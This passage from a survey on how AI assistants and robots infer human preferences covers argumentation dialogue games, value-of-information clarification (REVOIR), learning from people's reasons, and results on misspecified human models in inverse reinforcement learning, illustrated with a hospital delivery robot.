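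If the dialogue fails, at least one assumption must be false. Labreuche and colleagues conclude that the user fits no model in the family, but the theorem also allows for a user who fits one and argued carelessly. Failure is still a useful warning, which Bayes' rule does not give when an agent's prior leaves out the person's true wishes.

The theorem also assumes that anyone who argues that one option is better than another states everything they know that bears on the comparison, including what counts against their own side. This is a strong assumption, because people seldom volunteer the case against their own view. The example violates it. When the user argues for a, she mentions price and lightness but not the three criteria on which b is better, and the system's argument for b is equally one-sided. The omissions do no harm here because the system already knows how the bikes compare on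 every criterion.

The system's numbers also have to match the user's. If beating a bad bike scored 2 instead of 3, d would finish above c. If "very important" meant 3 instead of 2, d would finish second. The user could reject these results, but she has no move for correcting the numbers, so the dialogue could fail even though a weighted sum with different numbers would describe her preferences perfectly. A Bayesian system could include the numbers in θ and choose its next question by expected value of information, while the bike system's rules do not determine which of the remaining comparisons to ask about first.

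### Preferences that cannot change

Labreuche and colleagues observe that people's preferences are often incomplete, or not fixed, when they ask for advice. Their game allows for incomplete preferences but not for changing ones. The system can revise its own commitments, but the user has no retract move, so her commitment store only grows. If she decided halfway through that price did not matter, the system would have to declare failure. Labreuche and colleagues suggest that the system could instead challenge her earlier statements and remove those that no longer hold, but they leave this out of the game.

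In the talk *From Preference Elicitation to Explaining Decisions*, Ouerdane (2022), one of the game's designers, gives an example of what is missing. A customer discussing watches says she has changed her mind and now wants a classical model, and the adviser recommends a different watch. The talk lists handling inconsistency and uncertainty, and evaluating the outcome of a dialogue, among the open questions.

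The hospital robot's designer would have trouble with the game even if she never changed her mind, because she wants speed for urgent parcels and quiet for the rest. She could tell the system that speed is very important or unimportant, but not that its importance depends on the parcel. Labreuche and colleagues mention conditional preferences as a possible addition to the family of models. Somebody would have to add them before the dialogue, because the system can only choose among the models it has.

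### Estimating what a person believes

The bike system treats each statement as either known or unknown. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) instead uses arguments to update probabilities. Its program, Persona, estimates what a person believes rather than what she wants. It keeps a probability for each combination of true and false that she might assign to the statements under discussion.

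After each argument, Persona needs the probability p that the person thinks the argument is true. It calculates p from her stated confidence, σ. When σ is above s, the formula is:

p = ½ + ½ · ((σ − s) / (1 − s))^(1/r)

A mirror-image formula covers lower values of σ. The parameter s is the confidence that corresponds to a probability of one half, and r controls how much her stated confidence distorts the probability. The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

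The program then assigns a total probability of p to the combinations in which the argument's premises are true, and 1 − p to the rest. Within each group, the relative probabilities stay the same.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with abstract letters, but their numbers also fit the hospital. Suppose the robot tells the night nurse that it should take the ward corridor because it is faster. Her confidence in this argument is 0.6. With s = 0.5 and r = 1.5, p is about 0.67. She replies that the robot is not quiet and so should not take the ward corridor, and this time p is 0.9. Three statements give eight possible views:

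| The nurse's possible views | At the start | After the robot's argument | After her reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ward corridor is faster, and the robot should take it (2 views) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| The robot is not quiet, and should not take it (2 views) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Anything else (4 views) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

As an unwanted side effect, the update lowers the probability that the nurse believes the ward corridor is faster, from 0.78 to 0.53, although she said nothing about speed. The logic treats "if it is faster, the robot should take it" as a rule without exceptions, so rejecting the conclusion makes the premise less probable. Prakken's systems avoid this by allowing a counterargument to defeat an argument without rejecting its premises.

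Tang and colleagues tested Persona with 200 people and kept the data from 184. An AI assistant argued with each person about whether a fictional venue would suit a company's team-building event. The dialogues built on a protocol from *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) that is meant to produce understanding rather than agreement. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue. Persona used the earlier rounds to fit s and r to each person and then predicted the next ranking.

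The table gives the percentage of participants for whom the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of at least 0.75. With four views to rank, random guessing would reach that correlation about 17% of the time.

| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 37.5 | 39.1 | 40.8 | 46.7 |
| Same s and r for everybody | 35.3 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 45.1 |
| No adjustment of stated confidence | 32.6 | 35.3 | 38.0 | 45.1 |
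| Older method, first version | 26.1 | 25.0 | 24.5 | 33.7 |
| Older method, second version | 24.5 | 26.6 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Persona was significantly better than both older versions in every round. Both are weak baselines because they rule out every view that conflicts with the latest argument, however unsure the person is. Persona's advantage over its simpler variants was small and no longer significant in round 5. A separate test of how well it estimated people's belief in individual arguments found no significant advantage over the variant without the adjustment (p = 0.57). The study therefore supports updating probabilities from arguments, but gives much weaker support for fitting s and r to each person.

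Tang and colleagues plan to use these estimates to generate more persuasive arguments. This would make Persona more like the tuition-fee chatbot than like an agent that tries to find out what a person wants.

### Learning from the reasons behind a choice

Other researchers collect reasons from many people and use them to train a model, without holding a dialogue. Reasons are useful because a choice between two options often doesn't reveal which difference mattered.

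*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase this in English. The other, longer answer asks what the two odd words mean. The judge preferred the longer answer and wrote that the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. A program given only this choice might instead infer a preference for detail.

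The method in *Beyond Preferences* turns such reasons into a constitution, a list of written principles for training a language model. A language model first rewrites each reason as a general principle. The program then groups similar principles and summarises each group. Finally, it scores each summary by how well it predicts people's choices:

score = correct predictions / (choices to which the principle is relevant + 9)

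The 9 penalises principles that are rarely relevant. A principle that is right in all nine relevant cases scores 0.5, while one that is right in 90 out of 100 scores 0.83.

Bell and colleagues compared their constitution with one that an earlier method had inferred from choices alone. Of 51 participants, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But only five of its ten principles came from reasons for choices, while the rest came from a survey in which people described the values AI should follow. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and these themes were much more common in the survey than in the reasons. The survey could therefore account for most of the preference. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set.

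Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, isolate the effect of reasons more clearly. In their simulations, a robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes. During training for the picking task, the larger cube is always red, so the choices alone don't show whether size or colour matters. Each choice can come with the reason that the cube is larger. The program represents the reason and the robot's movements as vectors, and learns to predict the choice from the part of the movement vector that points in the same direction as the reason vector.

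The test for the picking task swaps the colours and measures how often the learned reward favours the right cube:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choices from this task only | 54% |
| Choices from two tasks | 60% |
| Choices from two tasks, with reasons as an extra thing to predict | 62% |
| Choices from two tasks, with reasons used to explain them | 82% |

Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the choices came with reasons. Reasons can help, but only if the program uses them in the right way. However, the reasons in this experiment were synthetic and always correct, while real people's reasons may be wrong.

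Reasons can also establish priorities. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people compare two driving clips and name the most serious reason for their preference. A crash takes priority over any difference in speed, much as an audience's highest-ranked value takes priority over its other values in value-based argumentation.

None of these methods lets people dispute what a program has inferred from their reasons. Bell and colleagues recommend that the people affected discuss and ratify a constitution before anyone uses it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, build a correction step into the learning itself. After each choice, their program states in plain language what it would infer, for example that the person likes emotional films. In one version people keep or remove each statement, and in another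 they can change its strength. The table gives the change in accuracy on new choices, in percentage points, compared with the same program without this feedback:

| Feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each statement | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change its strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In all four cases, participants preferred the program's summary of their tastes when it had used their feedback, including in the film version that predicted their choices no better than before. The bike system treats the user's agreement as the sign of success, but a user who doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions might also endorse a ranking that doesn't predict her choices.

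## Language-model assistants that decide when to ask

The bike system keeps asking until its user has accepted every comparison. An assistant that people use for dozens of small requests a day cannot ask that many questions, so it has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) makes this decision for assistants built on language models. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues describe it in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026).

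### A conversation as an assistance game

The state of the game is the outside world and everything the user and the assistant have written so far. The hidden θ is the user's intent, written in plain language. The user opens with a request. The assistant can then ask a question or act, either by answering the request or doing something in the world. The shared reward is the quality of the final result minus the time and effort the user spends on the messages.

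Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had already built an assistant that asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But it can ask only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and the conversation ends when it acts. REVOIR can ask open questions and take into account that the user may correct it after it acts.

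### Simulating the user's reply

One of the test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. REVOIR handles such a request in five steps:

1. A language model lists five things that the user might mean. On later turns it can keep, change or drop earlier guesses.
2. The model scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the whole conversation. The program scales the scores so that they add up to 1, and uses these weights as its belief.
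3. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each guess. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
4. The model proposes five questions. For each question and each guess, it plays a user who means that and writes the reply.
5. The program updates its belief after each imagined reply, works out how good its answer would then be, and subtracts the cost of the messages. It asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now.

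Suppose there are only two guesses, with weight 0.7 on the 1947 film and 0.3 on the remake. The right name is worth 1, the wrong name is worth 0, and each extra exchange costs 0.1:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Edmund Gwenn", with no chance of correction | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Ask which film, then answer | 1 − 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Answer "Edmund Gwenn", and let the user correct it | 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) | 0.97 |

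REVOIR should ask a question if its first answer is final, but answer first if the user can correct it, because a correction is as informative as a reply and the user has to write one only 30% of the time. This reasoning suits mistakes that are easy to undo. If the hospital robot has already woken the ward, a correction comes too late, so the robot would have to weigh that harm before acting.

REVOIR uses a shortcut to value corrections. It sets the probability of a correction to 1 minus the largest weight, or 0.3 here, instead of simulating whether each possible user would object. It also adds the first answer's average score, assuming that any answer the user would correct is worth about 0. If "Edmund Gwenn" were worth 0.5 to someone who meant the remake, the value of answering first would be 0.85 + 0.27 = 1.12, which is more than a perfect answer is worth. The shortcut therefore favours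 answering first when a wrong answer is partly right.

### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, simulated a user who had one meaning in mind. It also scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

The experiments compared REVOIR with two methods that use the same kind of belief but aim to reduce uncertainty. One chooses questions by information gain minus a penalty for the messages. The other asks until its uncertainty falls below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant and no corrections, both came close to REVOIR's score but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

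The next table gives results for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Messages incur no penalty up to a word budget. The table shows the smallest budget (100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user) and the largest (400 and 200). Ordinary prompting here means ReAct, a common method in which the model writes a thought before each action.

| Method | Questions, answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Score |
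|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Ordinary prompting | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

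REVOIR's advantage is mainly that it asks fewer questions. It scores only slightly higher than the two uncertainty-based methods and, with the smallest budget, slightly lower than ordinary prompting, which needed about twice as many exchanges. A model that was given the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619, so there was limited room to improve.

REVOIR was also the only method to make good use of corrections. When users could correct it, its total number of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven budgets Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried, while the total rose for every other method that asked questions.

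Reasoning for longer does not necessarily help a model notice on its own that a request is ambiguous. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ordinary prompting at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its scores did not rise steadily. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models spend the extra effort on writing a better answer rather than on considering whether a question would help.

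When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly with more than minimal reasoning, it beat all the methods that asked questions, which counts against asking at all. However, the scoring did not penalise long answers, and when asked about Santa, the model listed actors from four productions. A reader can pick the right name from a short list, but this approach doesn't work when the assistant has to choose a single action, as the hospital robot does when it chooses a corridor.

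### Making breakfast for a stranger

In the second experiment, a robot in a text-based kitchen makes breakfast for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR asks all its questions before it starts cooking. The score is the share of the person's preferences that the breakfast satisfies:

| Method | Familiar people | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
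| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompting | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Robot that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With example profiles, REVOIR did much better than the fine-tuned policy and asked about a fifth as many questions. These profiles list the true preferences of the familiar people, so the prompt already contained the right profile in the 58.8% result for that group. The 56.0% result for new people is a better guide to how REVOIR would do with a stranger.

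The result also depends on how REVOIR represents its belief. The version in the table gives a separate probability to each of 16 preferences, which allows 65,536 combinations. Another version keeps six complete profiles and, without examples, satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ordinary prompting. Calculating the value of a question doesn't help much if none of the profiles is close to the user's actual preferences.

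### Goals that change during the conversation

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, found the same weakness when they tested how well a language model ranks possible answers to multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, comparing them in pairs identified it every time, while ranking them directly did so 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs was right only 33% of the time, and the other methods did about as well.

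Their own assistant, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), keeps a set of plain-language goals that can grow and shrink. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and then rule out dairy. A language model proposes goals after each round, removes those that no longer fit, and ranks the rest.

In REVOIR's game, the user's intent is fixed before she writes her first message, while GOOD's game lets it change, as the hospital designer's did when she narrowed her goal to urgent parcels. In GOOD, a language model looks at the likely and unlikely goals and decides whether to keep talking. It doesn't calculate the value of a question, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that the model's choices are optimal. In shopping, household and coding tasks with simulated users, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants without a list of goals, at a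 slightly higher cost per round.

### Training a model to ask

REVOIR needs no training, but it has to call a language model many times. With the smallest budget, it used about 10,600 tokens (pieces of text) per conversation, compared with 2,600 for ordinary prompting. Training a model to make the decision in a single step avoids most of this extra computation.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, had one language model play the user and trained another, the assistant, on its most successful conversations. The assistant can answer one reading of a question, answer several, or first ask a single clarifying question. Its instructions state the price of a question, α, and of each word in the answer, β, and its reward is:

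accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (number of words)

Asking therefore pays if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. The table shows how often three assistants asked a question as the price rose, with accuracy measured out of 100:

| Assistant | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |

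Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking increased. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but it listed several readings so often that its reward on ambiguous questions was still far below that of the much smaller trained model. An engineer therefore can't rely on stating the penalty in the instructions. REVOIR avoids this problem because the program subtracts the penalty itself.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of other agents in customer-service tasks. The model's reward is how much the user's reply raises the probability it assigns to the user's true goal, or zero if it asks nothing. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and each task took 0.3 more steps.

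Training cut one of these agents' questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, so information gain does not always lead to too many questions. The likely reason is that the goals in these tasks contain few irrelevant facts for the model to learn. However, the training requires a written copy of the true goal, which a benchmark can supply but a real user usually can't.

### Weak points in the evidence

These results all come from simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out customer-service tasks that usually rely on a simulated customer, and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, the simulated user in REVOIR's first experiment, scored 72.1. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Simulated users were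 too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and tended to change their approach quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. A gain of 3.7 points with one simulator may therefore not carry over to people.

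In a small check by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, people who read logged conversations agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 decisions to accept or reject an answer, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that it rejected. Real users might therefore correct REVOIR less often than the simulated one did. REVOIR's results held up when the simulated user gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time.

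REVOIR's belief is also only loosely Bayesian. A language model can calculate the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs, but these likelihoods often depend on irrelevant details such as typos, so REVOIR uses the 0-to-10 scores instead. A score of 5 means that the conversation neither supports nor contradicts a guess. If the user's reply strongly confirms one guess (10) and has no bearing on the other four (5 each), the confirmed guess gets a weight of 10/30, or one third. REVOIR would then put the chance of a correction at two thirds, even though the user had just made herself clear. The theorem that free information never hurts does not apply to this procedure.

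Finally, like many earlier systems, REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

### Free text without a protocol

The designer can type free text instead of choosing among the robot's prepared answers. If she types "speed, because this is a blood sample", REVOIR scores its guesses against the whole sentence and can add the guess that she wants speed only for samples. She can also object after the robot has chosen a route, without waiting for a question.

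Neither REVOIR nor GOOD keeps a commitment store. REVOIR has the transcript, which contains everything the designer has written but does not mark which statements she still stands by. On ambiguous questions, it recalculates the weights on its guesses from scratch after every message, so a guess she confirmed earlier can lose weight or disappear without her knowing. GOOD's list of goals is easier to read and looks more like a commitment store, but it contains the program's conclusions about her, which she has not agreed to. GOOD also clears the list if the conversation gets too long for the language model. Ma and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting people correct the goals.

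The robot also does not have to answer the designer's "why" or retract its claim, as it would in a persuasion protocol. REVOIR's game has no message type for a question from the user. The closest thing in the first experiment is the simulated user's stock reply, "That is irrelevant," to a question that does not fit what it meant. A language model will usually explain its question if asked, but nothing ties that explanation to the calculation behind the question. This would be fairly easy to fix, since REVOIR already has the numbers for an honest reply. The robot could tell the designer that it puts a 60% probability on speed mattering most, and that her answer could change the route.

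Prakken's running score shows whether an objection still stands. This is harder to tell in REVOIR, where a correction only changes the weights. If the designer objects that the robot beeps at every ward door, the next plan might still go through the ward, and the program would not record that her objection remains unanswered. She would have to notice the problem and object again. The conversation ends when the user accepts the result or runs out of corrections, which were limited to five for the simulated user in the experiments. A real user might accept a bad result because she is tired of correcting it.

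## What each approach assumes about human reasoning

A user who accepts a bad result because she is tired of correcting it behaves just like one who is satisfied. To tell them apart, an agent must assume something about how people turn their wishes into behaviour. A robot that argues with its designer must assume instead that she can defend her wishes when challenged.

### Wishes and mistakes that fit the same behaviour

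In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that an agent cannot learn from observation alone how people plan. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. To make the agent's task as easy as possible, they assume that it already knows π and so can predict everything the person will do.

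Even then, every reward function is possible, because one can always pair it with a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Suppose the hospital robot's designer always carries parcels along the outer corridor. All of these pairs fit:

| Reward function | Planner | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet is good | Plans fairly well | She wants quiet and usually gets it |
| Quiet is bad | The same planner with its aim reversed | She wants noise but plans as if she wanted quiet |
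| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward | She wants nothing and walks that way out of habit |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward | She wants exactly what she does |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward | She dislikes everything she does |

The noisily rational formula has the same ambiguity. It depends only on the product of β and the reward, so a designer with β = 0.5 who wants quiet makes the same choices as one with β = −0.5 who wants noise equally strongly. The robot in earlier examples avoided this problem only because its human model excluded negative values of β.

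The simplest pair is probably not the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward produces π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The last three pairs in the table need only π and a little extra code, which puts them close to the minimum. The realistic pair in the top row probably needs far more, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, its planner would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

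Simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs over the realistic one. It also cannot distinguish the realistic pair from its reversed version, which adds only two minus signs.

This argument is partly informal. It requires a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language where the realistic pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the realistic pair is complicated, citing evidence that people disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier judgement, about which choices are rational.

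More data would not help, because the agent already predicts the person perfectly. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, contrasts this with physics, where anyone can use either of two theories that make identical predictions. An agent that acts for the designer has to choose between the pairs, because it should keep the ward quiet under one and wake everybody under another. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without further assumptions, the agent cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

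### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible, because people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. To do this, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for a minimal set that would let an agent learn the rest from data.

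In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest one possible assumption, that people make rational use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits then make sense as a way to avoid the effort of planning, and a decision made after long thought is better evidence of what someone wants than a hurried one. This assumption makes it less plausible that the designer secretly wants noise, because planning carefully for the opposite of one's goal saves no effort. Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues say only that it may avoid the problem.

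*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that engineers can also learn the planner from data instead of adding biases by hand. But researchers who tried to learn general biases from people's behaviour in similar tasks found this difficult without prior knowledge (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, 2022). The most useful human models in the Minecraft project combined data with an assumption that people seek reward.

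The robot could ask the designer whether she took the long way round on purpose. Her answer is also an action, so it is consistent with a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is much weaker than the assumption that they plan well, which is a good reason to combine several kinds of feedback. Answers can still be unreliable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

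Another option is to run an experiment on the person. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results how often each one succeeds. The observer sees only her choices. In one version she has a fixed bias: she perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with success rate μ then seems to her to succeed at the rate

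uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose parcels sent through the two corridors arrive on time in 80% and 60% of cases, but the designer notices only half of the on-time deliveries (u = 0.5, v = 0). She will behave exactly like an unbiased designer in a hospital where the rates are 40% and 30%. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who doesn't know the true rates can only guess which designer it is watching. A robot that logs its own delivery times could estimate those rates, so it would be in a better position to tell the designers apart.

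Confirmation bias works differently, because how much the user discounts a failure depends on how strongly she already trusts the option, so she may stay with the worse option forever. An observer can detect this bias by making the trusted option fail many times in a row, since only a biased user will carry on with it. The same test can't detect the fixed bias in the corridor example, because both designers recognise failures correctly.

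The hospital robot would have to make deliveries late on purpose to run this test, which its designer might not want. The theorem also assumes that the user follows one particular learning rule and has one of two known types of perception. It separates bias from preference only because Biechy and colleagues have excluded most of Armstrong and Mindermann's planners.

### How much a small error matters

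No human model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward. Hong and colleagues show that it may not. If actions are continuous, then for any set of observed actions there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. However, this person must depart from the model at precisely the actions the agent happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

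Their optimistic result limits the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(true behaviour, assumed behaviour)]

Here θ\* is the true parameter and θ̃ the inferred one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number c is large when a change in θ quickly makes the observed actions less likely. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as θ increases, a further increase must not make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

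Hong and colleagues tested the bound in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. In simulations, the demonstrator was too short-sighted, misunderstood how the craft moved or was still learning the task. Ten people also played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A model that assumed skilful flying would therefore tend to put their target in the wrong place. As the researchers gradually changed the model from near-perfect play to the behaviour of these players, the error in the inferred target fell, and there was no sign that a small modelling error could make the inference badly wrong. But in all these tests the agent inferred only a single number, such as the position of the pad.

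Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the agent is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions change the world, the reward function it infers cannot be guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, and two reward functions that far apart are already close to unrelated.

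For example, suppose someone gains 900 for entering the linen room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of an immediate one, so the visit is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, and she doesn't mind passing through. At 0.95 it is worth 900 − 950 = −50, and she avoids the room. A robot that assumes 0.9 when the true figure is 0.95 would have to infer a different reward function to explain why she avoids it. If the gain and loss were larger and still almost cancelled, an even smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

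Few people have wishes like this, which may be why Hong and colleagues found only small errors when they tested short-sighted demonstrators. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward function is not excluded.

The two papers also measure error differently. Suppose one designer prefers the outer corridor by 0.01 and another prefers the ward corridor by the same amount. With β at 0.5, they choose the outer corridor 50.1% and 49.9% of the time, so it is nearly impossible to tell them apart by their choices. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the size of rewards and treats the two preferences as opposites. They criticise Hong and colleagues' squared distance because it would treat these preferences as almost identical. Skalse and Abate's measure is better for an agent that will pursue the inferred reward as hard as it can,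 but in this case a mistake would reduce either designer's reward by only 0.01.

A wrong β is harmless in Skalse and Abate's theory because it only multiplies the inferred reward function by a constant. If a person is twice as reliable as the agent assumes, the agent infers rewards that are twice as large. The hospital robot can't rescale rewards this way, because each of its two candidate values of θ has fixed rewards. A wrong β therefore makes it learn too much or too little from each trip.

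*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task but otherwise behaves as the model assumes. Apart from the usual estimation error, the reward the agent learns from her works as well in new settings as her own slightly mistaken reward does. This fits Skalse and Abate's theorem that the noisily rational model gives accurate results only if the person's behaviour is noisily rational for some reward function close to her true one. Short-sighted people may not meet this condition. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who looks only four steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off. An agent using the noisily rational model would infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large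 one. In simulations, using the wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves. Some biases made a person's wishes easier to infer when the agent knew about them.

Most of these models also treat a person's policy as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning how to act, and assumes less about them than earlier work that modeled them as noisily optimal or greedy learners.

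### How people judge arguments

A dialogue protocol doesn't need a planner to interpret a move, but it relies on the person's ability to state her reasons, recognise when an argument attacks hers, keep track of her commitments and retract a claim she can no longer defend.

*Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people accept an argument again once another argument has defeated its attacker, as Dung's rules require. In one example, argument A is that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. Argument B attacks A on the grounds that the battery must be working because somebody changed it today. Argument C defends A on the grounds that nobody can have changed the battery because the garage was closed.

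Twenty people read six such sets and rated their confidence in A's conclusion on a 7-point scale after each argument. Their ratings fell after B and rose again after C, but not to the original level. Under Dung's rules, A is just as acceptable at the end as at the beginning.

In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment with 130 people, 103 of whom completed it. Each person rated four of eight sets. The average rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after all three arguments, a small but statistically significant drop.

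The drop may occur because people set aside their own doubts for the sake of the experiment until the experimenter raises an objection, and then start to think of others. In that case, presenting all three arguments at once should have produced higher final ratings, but another 130 people who saw them that way gave similar ratings. A third group of 130 first read general rules, such as that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed. Their ratings were higher overall, but the drop remained. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues therefore can't say what causes it. They also warn that participants may interpret the examples differently from the experimenters. For instance, someone who thinks Alex could have changed the battery at home has a good reason not to trust A completely.

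A drop of 0.4 points is not a serious problem for protocols, which are meant to regulate arguments rather than predict confidence. But it means the designer may be less sure of *ward* after she successfully answers the robot's objection about the night log, even though *ward* is still in her store.

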